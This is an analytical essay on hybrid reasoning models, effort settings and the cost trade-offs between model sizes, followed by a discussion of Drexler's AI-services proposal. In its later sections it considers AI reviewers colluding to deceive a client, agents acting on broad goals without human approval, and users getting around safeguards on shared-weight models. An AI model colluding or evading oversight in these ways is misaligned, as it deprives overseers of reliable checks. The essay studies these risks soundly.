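On 7 October 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that GPT-6 Sol powers Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, while the Pro option uses GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, for both ordinary answers and the Think button. (The help page still gives the version as GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the release note says GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI may not have updated the page yet.)

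For the first time since GPT-5, OpenAI uses one model name, GPT-6 Sol, for the whole range from an instant answer to very long thinking. This is the strongest sign so far that it has merged the fast model with the reasoning model. If the name refers to one set of weights and Instant can answer without a reasoning passage, GPT-6 Sol is a hybrid reasoning model with effort levels.

However, OpenAI's model names are weak evidence about which weights a product uses. "GPT-5" covered at least four models in ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for chat but not in ChatGPT Work or Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming. Two versions of Sol therefore seem to have been in use under one name. OpenAI also warns in its Enterprise documentation that the model underlying Instant can change as newer models arrive.

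As of the end of October 2026, OpenAI had not announced in its ChatGPT release notes that it had completed the merger it promised when it released GPT-5. It has not disclosed whether Instant and the higher settings of GPT-6 Sol share all their weights, whether Instant ever reasons before it answers, or how it trained the different levels. It also has not disclosed the architectures of the original GPT-5's models and router. One network most likely serves all four settings now, but only OpenAI can confirm this.

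### Why the router failed

Poor model selection was clearly the problem on the first day, when the router did not work, but it is harder to blame for what happened later. OpenAI repaired the router, trained it on users' behaviour and kept it for paying customers for another year, which it is unlikely to have done if the router's choices had been very bad. But OpenAI also said the router might return to the Free plan once the technology improved, which suggests it was not satisfied with those choices. Without an error rate, nobody outside the company can tell how good they were.

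The evidence about waiting is better because it does not depend only on WIRED's unnamed source. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had found that users preferred faster responses. It reduced Standard again in February. These settings were for people who had chosen a reasoning model. ChatGPT also gained an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short, and GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, so that people have something to read.

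Waiting also changes what counts as a good selection. In the rule for when thinking pays, the cost c covered only the bill. If waiting costs the user w, thinking pays when

V × (p₁ − p₀) > c + w

On the hard question in the earlier example, thinking was worth 27.5 cents and cost 16 cents, so the model should think if waiting time is ignored. If thinking takes three minutes and the user values that time at $3 an hour, waiting adds 15 cents. The total cost rises to 31 cents, and the user is better off with the quick answer. A router based only on accuracy and computing costs would wrongly choose reasoning. On a free plan, OpenAI pays the computing cost, c, and the user bears the waiting cost, w, so both can lose from a decision that improves the answer.

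How much people mind waiting depends on what they are doing. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort to shorten waits, users objected because they preferred better work. Programmers with a hard task may accept a delay that someone asking ChatGPT for a dinner recipe would not. The request may not show which kind of user sent it, and neither a router nor a hybrid model can choose well without that information.

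There is much less evidence against using separate models in itself. Having two models did cause some of OpenAI's difficulties, since they responded differently to people in distress until OpenAI retrained one of them, and OpenAI had to develop and release two lines of models. But a single network that decided to think for three minutes would have kept free users waiting just as long, and the computing would still have cost money. OpenAI also ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro more than three weeks before it brought GPT-6 Sol to ordinary conversations in ChatGPT, so it did not simply replace the router with a network that makes the same choice.

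OpenAI could now distinguish between these explanations more clearly. If Luna is one network behind both ordinary answers and the Think button, OpenAI could let the model decide when to think for some free users, leave the button to others, and compare how often each group returns to ChatGPT. If the first group returned less often, separate weights could not be the cause.

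## What an effort setting saves, and when a second model is still needed

The cost of an answer is roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. An effort setting changes the number of tokens, while a smaller model lowers the price of each one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Qwen still offer several sizes of model because neither way of saving fully replaces the other.

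### The cost of one answer

At September 2026 list prices, a million output tokens cost $20 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $10 on the smaller Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. As an illustration, an answer might take 500 tokens and the thinking before it another 8,000, though real requests vary widely.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (500 tokens) | $0.01 | $0.005 |
| Thinking and answer (8,500 tokens) | $0.17 | $0.085 |

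The larger model without thinking costs less than an eighth as much as the smaller one with it. Thinking multiplies the number of tokens by 17, while choosing Opus over Sonnet only doubles the price of each. In general, the larger model without thinking is cheaper when

larger model's price / smaller model's price < tokens with thinking / tokens without

A developer cannot guarantee the one-cent answer, because thinking is always on in Opus 5.5. But Opus's answer would cost less than Sonnet's answer with 8,000 thinking tokens as long as Opus used fewer than 3,750.

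Developers can get a direct answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by setting effort to "none", which actually turns reasoning off, according to documentation from the software company Docker. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna. A 500-token answer costs 1.5 cents from Sol, the largest model, without reasoning, and 5.1 cents from Luna, the smallest, with 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

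The result reverses when the price gap is wide enough. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.50 per million output tokens for requests with up to 100,000 input tokens, a fortieth of Opus 5.5's price. At that price, Haiku's answer with 8,000 thinking tokens costs 0.43 cents, less than half as much as a direct answer from Opus.

Customers also pay for input, which can again change which model is cheaper. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5. If the question comes with a report of 50,000 tokens, Opus without thinking costs 21 cents in all, and Sonnet with thinking costs 18.5 cents. The two cost the same at 37,500 input tokens. But if the provider has already cached the report for both models (kept the results of processing it), reusing it costs 1 cent on either model, so the total is 2 cents for Opus and 9.5 cents for Sonnet.

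Output tokens can account for less than half the cost of agent work. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort wrote about 15,000 tokens and cost $1.04 per task. Those tokens cost 45 cents at $30 per million, so input must account for most of the rest. This supports the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that cost per task is a better guide than cost per token.

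The price of a token depends on how soon the customer needs it as well as on the model's size. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for faster output from Opus 5.5, and gives a 50 per cent discount to customers who can wait for a batch of requests to finish. At the discounted rate, Opus's output costs $10 per million tokens, the same as Sonnet's at the normal rate.

### Why one model is cheaper to run than two

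Providers save money too when a hybrid replaces a fast model and a reasoning model of the same size, partly because quick requests and reasoning requests can run on the same machines. The table shows an invented example of how many machines a company might need over a day.

| Time of day | Direct answers | Thinking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Afternoon | 100 | 40 | 140 |
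| Evening | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Busiest time | 100 | 90 | 140 |

The company needs 190 machines to run two separate models, 100 for one and 90 for the other. A single hybrid model needs 140, or 26 per cent fewer, because the two kinds of request peak at different times.

If both peaked in the afternoon, this saving would disappear, but sharing would still help with random surges. Suppose each kind of request needs 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company keeps a reserve of three standard deviations. Two separate groups then need 130 machines each, or 260 in total. If the surges are independent, the combined demand has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so a shared group needs about 242 machines.

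A company with two models can recover part of the saving by moving machines from one to the other during the day. Each move requires loading a different set of weights, so this works better for a predictable evening peak than for a sudden surge.

A second model also takes up memory. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes for its weights, and keeping R1 loaded as well doubles that. This matters little to a large provider, which runs many copies of each model anyway. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines might have to buy twice the hardware to add a second.

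In long conversations, lowering the effort on Opus 5.5 instead of switching to Sonnet 5.5 also saves money by keeping the cache. Reading a cached conversation of 200,000 tokens costs 4 cents on Opus, while Sonnet would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning, which costs 40 cents. Sonnet's output is $10 per million tokens cheaper, so with replies of equal length, switching saves money on that turn only if the reply is longer than 36,000 tokens.

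Even with one network, changing the effort level can make the cached text unusable. Anthropic warns that this can happen when the level is set for a whole request, because that setting affects how the API builds the prompt. Processing the 200,000 tokens again would then cost 80 cents instead of 4. On several newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, developers can keep the cache by changing the level with a message inside the conversation. According to AWS, switching between adaptive thinking and an explicit on or off setting also breaks the cache for earlier messages, but not for the system prompt or tool descriptions.

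### How much accuracy a lower setting gives up

ARC Prize tests abstract reasoning and has published scores for several models at more than one effort level. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026), *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and includes the cost per task where it is available for all levels.

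| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-1 | 74.8% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 87.0% | No such level tested |
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 65.1% | 67.1% | No such level tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2%, $1.68 | 71.7%, $2.39 | 72.1%, $2.74 | Not listed | Did not finish |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | Not tested | Not tested | 97.5% | Not tested | 97.5% |
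| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | Not tested | Not tested | 88.3% | Not tested | 90.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first increase in effort. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's AI company, gained 34 points on ARC-AGI-2 between low and medium effort, and only 6 more between medium and extra high. On the easier puzzles, it gained nothing beyond medium. If a customer always ran Grok at low effort to save money, it would fail more than half of the harder puzzles it could solve at higher settings.

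We can apply the threshold rule for when thinking is worth its cost to each increase in Opus 4.8's effort setting. Moving from low to medium effort solves about 9.5 more tasks in every hundred and costs 71 cents more per task, or about $7.50 for each additional solved task. Moving from medium to high solves only 0.4 more tasks in every hundred and costs 35 cents more per task, or about $85 for each additional solved task. A gain that small could be due to chance, which makes high effort look even less worthwhile. Opus 4.8 could not finish the test at max effort because its requests kept timing out.

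ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical of models tested with increasing amounts of thinking. Anthropic similarly says that most of Fable 5.2's capability is already available at high effort, and that max often adds only a small gain over extra high at a greater cost.

On longer tasks, extra effort can keep improving results. AA-Briefcase, another of Artificial Analysis's tests, gives models realistic office tasks from complex projects and rates the results on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The Decoder reports the costs for Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the times and the number of turns, or steps the agent takes.

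| Effort | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Extra high | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Max | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

Opus 5 rated 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at max. On the usual chess scale, a 250-point lead means winning about 81 per cent of the time. At high effort, Opus 5 rated above Claude Fable 5's 1574, so more than 104 of the 250 points came from the step between medium and high. Much of the cost of higher effort here comes from taking more turns, which an agent can use to check a figure or rewrite a section. On a puzzle, the model may have nothing left to do once it has found the rule.

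More effort does not help much if the model lacks the necessary skill. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. Grok 4.6 scored 2.11 per cent at extra high effort, its highest tested level, in a run that cost $5,612. Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent at high effort, the middle of its five levels. Someone who needs this kind of work would gain far more from switching models than from raising Grok's effort.

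### A large model at low effort or a small one at high effort?

The three GPT-5.6 models allow the fairest comparison of sizes because they come from one developer and one generation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the most cost-efficient. Artificial Analysis measured the following results at max effort.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
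|---|---|---|
| Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Terra | 55 | $0.55 |
| Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that for every effort level of Terra, some level of Sol or Luna was either better at no extra cost or equally good for less. A customer choosing by this index would therefore never need Terra, the middle model, even though the table makes it look like a sensible compromise. No setting of Sol, the large model, was at least as good as Luna, the small one, for the same money, so effort settings could fill the gap between the two but could not replace Luna. The index averages over many kinds of work, so Terra may still be the best choice for some tasks.

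The need for a second model also depends on whether the task requires knowledge or step-by-step reasoning. Among Qwen's April 2025 hybrids, the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking scored far higher on the 2025 AIME than the 235-billion-parameter flagship without it. But the flagship without thinking scored higher on MMLU-Redux and GPQA, probably because it had learned more facts.

A larger model can also need fewer tokens to reach the same result. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort beat the smaller Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points and used 48 per cent fewer tokens. At $25 per million output tokens for Opus and $15 for Sonnet, Opus's output cost about 13 per cent less in total.

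Other results favour the smaller model. In a chart that Willison describes, DeepSeek's small V4 Flash at max effort scored 50 on the Intelligence Index for about 3 cents a task. Kimi K3, a larger model from another developer, scored no higher at low effort and cost about ten times as much. DeepSeek charges unusually little, so the cost difference reflects pricing and engineering as well as model size.

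Newer models often beat older ones of a higher tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 at max effort came within 0.5 per cent of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a programming test, at half the cost per task. Opus 5 came out about a month after Fable 5, and that may matter more than the effort level. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 at lower effort levels gave slightly less performance for the money than the GPT-5.6 family. A company that chose a model and an effort setting in June would have had good reason to test both again in July.

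OpenAI's figures, quoted by Willison, suggest that lowering the effort and choosing a smaller model can each save a great deal. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, Sol scored 53.6 at its best. At medium effort it scored 1.7 points less, but still beat Claude Fable 5 by 11.4 points at roughly a quarter of the cost. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, also beat Fable 5, at about one-sixteenth of its cost. If these estimates are right, they cost about a quarter as much as Sol at medium effort. But developers can choose tests that favour their models, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 80 per cent and Sol 64.6.

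### Size tiers remain

A provider that keeps several model sizes gives up some of the savings from running one model. Claude has four tiers, and without hybrids Anthropic would need eight models to offer both fast answers and long reasoning in each. Hybrids remove the need for separate fast and reasoning models, but providers still keep several sizes, mainly because of cost and latency (the time a user waits).

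An effort setting can't close the cost gap between a large model and a small one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists $2.37 per task for Fable 5.1 at low effort and $0.21 for Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, so Fable costs about 11 times as much even at its cheapest setting. Fable is far more capable, scoring 53 at max effort against Haiku's 17, but a company that sorts support messages doesn't need most of that ability.

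The same comparison lists output speeds of 109 tokens a second for Haiku 4.5 and 65 for Fable 5.1. A 500-token direct answer would take about 5 seconds from Haiku and 8 from Fable, not counting the wait for the first token. If Haiku first used 8,000 thinking tokens, it would need 78 seconds. A large model that answers directly is therefore faster than a small one that thinks first, but the small one is faster when both answer directly. Effort levels don't make a network produce each token faster. A provider can increase token speed in other ways, as Anthropic does for Opus at double the price, but a customer who wants a quick and cheap answer still needs a small model.

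The model tiers overlap. Anthropic tells developers who run Haiku 5.5 at extra high or max effort to compare it with Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed. At those levels, the smaller model may lose its advantages in cost and speed.

### Agents that hand work to cheaper models

Agents often use a large and a small model on the same job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* describes Sonnet 4.5 breaking a complex problem into steps and directing several copies of Haiku 4.5, which complete the subtasks in parallel. Anthropic now promotes Haiku 5.5 for similar supporting work, including summarising, classifying and routing requests, and shortening an agent's record of earlier steps (compaction).

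The reason is mostly cost. Suppose an agent hands out 20 subtasks, each with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the prices above, they cost $1.20 in total on Opus 5.5 and 3 cents on Haiku 5.5, which charges $0.10 per million input tokens. Lowering the effort on Opus cannot bring the total below 80 cents, because that is the cost of the input. Running the subtasks in parallel also shortens the wait, though several copies of one large model could do that too.

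Handing over a subtask avoids the cache problem that makes switching models mid-conversation expensive, because the small model receives a short new prompt instead of the whole history. But the large model has to write that prompt well and check the result. If Haiku misses something and Opus has to repeat the work, the failed attempt costs a fraction of a cent in tokens and adds a delay. An error that nobody notices may do much more harm.

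A developer can run subtasks on the same large model at low effort instead of sending them to a cheaper model. Anthropic lists subagents, the helpers that carry out subtasks, as a typical use of low effort. Using the large model makes sense when the subtasks need its knowledge, or when there are too few of them to justify testing a second model.

### Models that run on a device

Lowering the effort setting reduces the computation for an answer, but the machine still has to hold all the model's weights in memory, even for a one-word answer. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 335 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. Running a model on a laptop or phone therefore requires a separate, smaller network.

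One candidate for a laptop is MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB had released by early December 2026. Judging by its name, it has 15 billion weights and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. It would need about 7.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Artificial Analysis gave it an index score of 11, the highest of any open model that uses fewer than 4 billion weights per token, but far below the scores of leading hosted models.

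People accept a local model's lower quality mainly because it works without an internet connection and confidential text can stay on the device. It also avoids the round trip to a distant server, which helps with short tasks such as completing a sentence. Long thinking is less attractive on a local model because the device's own processor has to generate every token, which drains the battery.

### Specialist models and restricted access

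Some models remain separate because of what they can do. ChatGPT Voice, for example, still has its own speech model. Speech requires a particular skill and low latency, since even a few seconds of silence disrupt a conversation.

Cybersecurity is another such field. In September 2026, iClarified reported that Google had launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside the general Gemini 3.8 Flash. Extra training could make a model better at finding and fixing software faults. The same skills help attackers, and a separate product makes it easier to control who can use them. It is unclear from the product's name whether Google trained separate weights or restricted the same ones differently.

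Anthropic seems to separate Claude Fable from its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos, mainly to control access. It gives identical effort advice for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and charges the same for cached text on the 5.1 versions of both, so the two probably have much in common, even if they do not share all their weights. Selling them separately lets Anthropic decide which customers get which abilities, which a customer's effort setting cannot do.

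## Does consolidation count against separate AI services?

Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI could consist of many services predates the models discussed here. He set it out at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He first shared the text in parts between December 2016 and November 2018, when a typical AI product did one thing, such as translating sentences or recognising faces. He argued against the common expectation that the most capable AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world.

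### What a service is

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Acquiring more computers or resisting shutdown would not improve the translation, so a system trained only to translate well and efficiently has no use for either.

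No single service has to do everything, because some services develop new ones. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, development services work out what the client wants, then design, train and test a system for it. Together, the services can then take on any task. Complex services also use simpler ones. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech recognition, and a developer can build and improve each of these separately.

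Drexler expected different kinds of services to run on "substantially distinct computational systems" because he thought much knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A company does not train every employee in organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations, because different people can learn these subjects at the same time and each subject helps little with the others. He thought similar considerations applied to machines, and found it implausible that reinforcement learning on one system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving.

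### Why he expected services to be safer

Much of the safety in Drexler's proposal comes from handling the parts separately. A developer can test a component before building it into something larger, limit what it knows, and keep each released version fixed, since learning happens during development, not in the finished product.

Separate systems can also check each other. If one system proposes a bridge design, others can look for flaws in it, provided they do not collude to deceive the client. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of systems, similar histories and goals, and repeated dealings that all of them can observe. He therefore recommends using many different systems with different information, assigning some of them to find flaws, and carrying no memory over from one problem to the next.

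He doesn't claim this makes AI safe. Criminals could use the services, companies could use them to make products more addictive, and someone could use them to build the kind of dangerous agent the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Several services working together might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

### Shared networks in the proposal

In 2019, Drexler already knew of a case of consolidation, a Google translation network trained on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million weights, no more than Google's network for a single pair, and its translations were "reasonably close" in quality to those of the best single-pair networks. Later multilingual networks did better than the earlier single-pair ones.

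He used translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still do only one job, since knowledge of chemistry, history and sport would simply make it better at translating. He also expected specialist components to overlap, so that a component for chemistry textbooks might draw on one trained on mathematics. He thought the best division of expertise would be "soft", and that developers would choose it for efficiency, not to restrict any component's knowledge.

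Drexler returned to the proposal in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different services. He conceded that these models significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that an all-purpose system would be too complex to be worth building. However, he noted that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. His newer proposal, called an open agency, gives several models defined roles, such as proposing plans and criticising them.

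In the same piece, he predicted that leading general-purpose language models would very likely use several models, even for language tasks. Hybrids are evidence against this prediction, since one network now does what two used to do, but agents that pass subtasks to smaller models support it.

### The argument from consolidation

Someone who takes the spread of hybrids as evidence against Drexler needs four premises:

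1. Developers merged their fast models with their slow ones.
2. They did this because one network served customers better or more cheaply.
3. What holds for fast and slow answers also holds for different tasks.
4. Drexler's proposal needs a separate network for each service.

If all four were true, the services would gradually disappear into one network and there would be nothing left of the proposal.

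The first premise is mostly true. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Qwen have each trained one network for both modes, and OpenAI probably has too. Qwen temporarily split the modes into separate networks. But developers still sell separate large and small networks.

The second premise is better supported on cost than on quality. With one network, the provider needs fewer machines and less reprocessing and maintenance. But in the controlled comparison at Case Western Reserve, the hybrid did slightly worse than the thinking-only model, and mode leakage made its direct answers much longer.

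If one network did every job better, nobody would have a reason to buy a specialist model. But if its main advantage is that it is cheaper to run and maintain, a customer with enough work of one kind may still save money with a specialist, as Junyang Lin's account of Qwen's high-volume customers suggests.

### From two speeds to two tasks

The third premise is the weakest. Fast and slow answers apply different amounts of computation to the same task. The equation with the nested square roots requires the same algebra whether the model works through it or answers at once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 shared a base model, so a network that replaced them had little new to learn about the world and mainly had to learn when to write out its reasoning.

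Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover part of it. In this picture, V3 and R1 were two tiles covering much the same area, and merging them left the rest of the space unchanged. Translating a contract and steering a car are far apart because they differ in their inputs, the knowledge they require, the delay users will accept and the harm a mistake can do.

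Some of the savings from merging do carry over to different tasks. In the earlier example of random surges, sharing a network between two kinds of request saved 7 per cent of the machines. Twenty services of that size, with 100 machines each and a reserve of 30, need 2,600 in all when they run separately. If they share one network, they need

20 × 100 + 3 × 10 × √20 ≈ 2,134

which is 18 per cent fewer. The incentive to share a network therefore grows with the number of services, as long as they all need a network of about the same size. A service that could run on a much smaller one may lose more from the higher price of each token than it gains from sharing.

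The direct evidence that different tasks can share weights is much stronger than anything we can infer from fast and slow models. Ordinary language models translate, summarise and write programs with one network. OpenAI merged its Codex programming models into its general line. Qwen3's last training stage covered more than 20 kinds of task in one network, with only a small loss in programming performance. In 2019, Drexler had expected little from training one system on a comprehensive range of tasks.

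So a critic can make a good case that many tasks will share a network, but hybrid reasoning adds little to that case. The case is strongest for text. Companies still sell specialist models for speech and some other work, and Drexler's example of conversation and driving combines tasks that are much less alike than any two in Qwen's training.

### One network behind many services

The fourth premise conflicts with Drexler's definition. He borrows the software engineering principle of separating what a system does from how it works inside. A designer who follows it first describes the behaviour a client needs, then looks for a way to produce it. Sharing weights is one way to produce the behaviour, so two services that share them are still separate services.

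As far as outsiders can tell, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable widely and restricts access to Mythos. Suppose a bank uses Fable to answer questions about its own software, while an approved security team uses Mythos to look for ways to break into a test network. These are two services in Drexler's sense, even if every weight is the same, because the clients, permitted tasks and limits are different.

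The example also shows that the proposal loses a source of safety when services share a network. A service with its own weights could be safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. A translation system trained only to translate, for instance, cannot break into a bank, because it never learned how. If Fable has the same weights as Mythos, it has the same underlying abilities, and only the safeguards keep Fable's customers from using it for work that Anthropic reserves for Mythos. Someone who gets around those safeguards can use all of the network's abilities.

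Training might accidentally weaken such restrictions, much as it made the off switch for thinking less reliable in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments involved two modes, not two sets of safeguards, but the result is reason for caution when a developer separates services by training one network to behave differently in each.

If one network can provide any number of services, perhaps no discovery could count against the proposal. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, raises a similar worry in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thinks the word "service" makes sense for present-day products but may become too vague for much more powerful systems. He points out that each part of the human brain performs some function, yet nobody would argue that a person is safe because the brain is a collection of services.

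Drexler's definition of a service still excludes any system, however many networks it uses, that chooses its own tasks, carries its goals and memories from one job to the next, and has no limit on its time or resources. Drexler also expected separate kinds of service to run on distinct systems, and every pair of tasks that moves into one network counts against that forecast.

### Do tools turn into agents?

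The essayist Gwern argues against a related idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information, such as a route on a map, while an agent AI acts on that information. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools, and lists Drexler's work as an argument for the opposite view.

The first reason is economic. As an AI gets faster, a human who approves each of its decisions takes up a larger share of the total time. If human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Or suppose a person spends ten minutes checking a report that took an agent 36 minutes to write. Dropping the check saves 22 per cent of the total time. Once the agent needs only four minutes, dropping the check saves 71 per cent, and a company in a hurry will be much more tempted to drop it.

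Gwern's second reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough training to learn when acting does not help. It can often do better because it can choose to look for missing data, use other software or spend longer on the difficult part of a problem. Gwern counts choosing how long to compute as an internal action.

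Adaptive thinking fits this account closely. Anthropic took a decision that developers used to make and trained the model to make it. The results of reinforcement learning fit too. Trial and reward greatly improved DeepSeek's R1-Zero at mathematics, although all it did was answer questions. (Most of its knowledge still came from predicting text in pre-training and not from acting.)

But a model that chooses how long to think about an equation still stops when it has answered. It is an agent in Gwern's broad sense and also a service in Drexler's, because Drexler counts stable agents with defined tasks as services. The two writers disagree about agents that act in the world on broad goals without a person's approval, and how long a model reasons has little bearing on that.

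On those agents, Drexler distinguishes quick decisions from strategic ones. He accepts that competition in a market or on a battlefield can push people to hand over decisions that depend on reaction time. For strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally suggest excellent options, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. This argument is reasonable for a company's five-year plan, but less convincing for the thousands of medium-sized decisions in between, such as which supplier to use or which customers to refund. No single one seems to need a manager's attention, but together they can determine what the company does.

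Gwern admits that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of failures that strike many systems at once may slow agents down. The argument about the best possible agent also leaves out the harm mistakes cause. An agent that does slightly better on average but occasionally deletes a customer's records may be worth less to the customer than a tool.

### Work that resists division

Like Drexler, Ngo expects AI services to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything. His main objection concerns what comes afterwards. Less powerful services are easier to make safe individually, but they are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

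He gives his own comments as an example of work that is hard to divide. To write them, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much else he knew. He doesn't see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay. He is fine with a system having parts, but objects to parts whose jobs people have to specify or understand, because networks that learn their own internal organisation usually perform better.

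Drexler's treatment of translation suggests the reply that one service with broad knowledge could write the whole essay. The task would still be bounded, since it ends when the essay is finished. But this moves the proposal towards the other half of Ngo's dilemma. A service that can take in a new theory, compare it with all it has learned and write a persuasive criticism is already powerful, and a developer has to make it safe without relying on limits on its knowledge.

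Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many AI services turn out to need similar abilities, it would probably be more efficient to unify them, and more efficient still if the unified system could pick up new tasks without retraining. He thinks such a system would be the kind of general AI that people worry about, rather than a service.

Hybrid reasoning models support the first part of this argument. Fast and slow models needed almost exactly the same abilities, and most of the developers discussed here had merged them within about a year of R1's release. Separate models have lasted longer for tasks whose requirements differ more, such as live speech. This suggests that the more two tasks have in common, the more likely developers are to use one model for both, which Drexler could accept.

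He would resist the second part because he separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform. A language model can follow instructions for a task it has never seen without changing its weights, and it keeps nothing afterwards unless the developer gives it a memory. A company can use the same network to sort invoices in one conversation and plan a conference in another, with no connection between the two. Each job is still limited even though the network is general. Adding a permanent memory and a standing instruction to increase profits would remove those limits, even if the weights stayed the same.

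Ngo expects competition to push companies to combine separate AI systems. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep one. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They differ here mainly on how likely it is.

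Even without such a merger, something has to assign work to the services and combine the results. Ngo argues that a system that does this for any task would need broad knowledge, great planning skill and very long periods of work, so it is hard to see how it could stay bounded. He guesses that Drexler would divide this system into bounded services too. In that case, Ngo writes, the real disagreement is about how well the divided version could compete.

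Today's agents contain a small version of the overseer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 hands subtasks to copies of Haiku 4.5, only Sonnet keeps track of the whole plan. The helpers are easy to limit, but it is hard to limit the model that directs them without making the whole system worse.

### Shared weights and shared faults

Drexler's safety checks depend on systems that make different mistakes, which is a problem if every service runs on one network. A reviewer with the same weights as the author may find an argument convincing for the same wrong reason.

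An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer misses one fault in ten. If two reviewers miss faults independently, both miss the same one with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose they share weights, and 5 per cent of all faults are invisible to both. Each still misses one fault in ten overall, so each misses 5.3 per cent of the remaining faults. The probability that both miss a fault is then

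0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

This rate is more than five times as high, although each reviewer is as good as before. A third independent reviewer would cut the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but a third reviewer with the same weights would leave it at about 1 in 20, even if the company's diagram shows the reviewers as separate services.

Drexler lists shared histories among the conditions that help systems collude, and copies of one network share a training history. In 2023, he answered that developers can make the copies differ through further training, reinforcement learning and prompts, and that they need not let the copies communicate or remember anything. Preventing communication and memory makes deliberate cooperation difficult, but it doesn't stop all the copies from making the same mistake independently. Different prompts may help with faults caused by how a request frames the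 problem, but they cannot supply a fact that the network never learned. Further training can supply that fact if the developer knows it is missing.

A company can also buy its reviewer from another developer. If Claude writes a program and a Qwen model checks it, consolidation at Anthropic does not affect the check. But models from different companies may share faults, because developers train on overlapping collections of public text and sometimes on each other's output. DeepSeek, for example, trained small Qwen models on answers from R1, so a reviewer with Qwen in its name may have learned partly from another developer's model.

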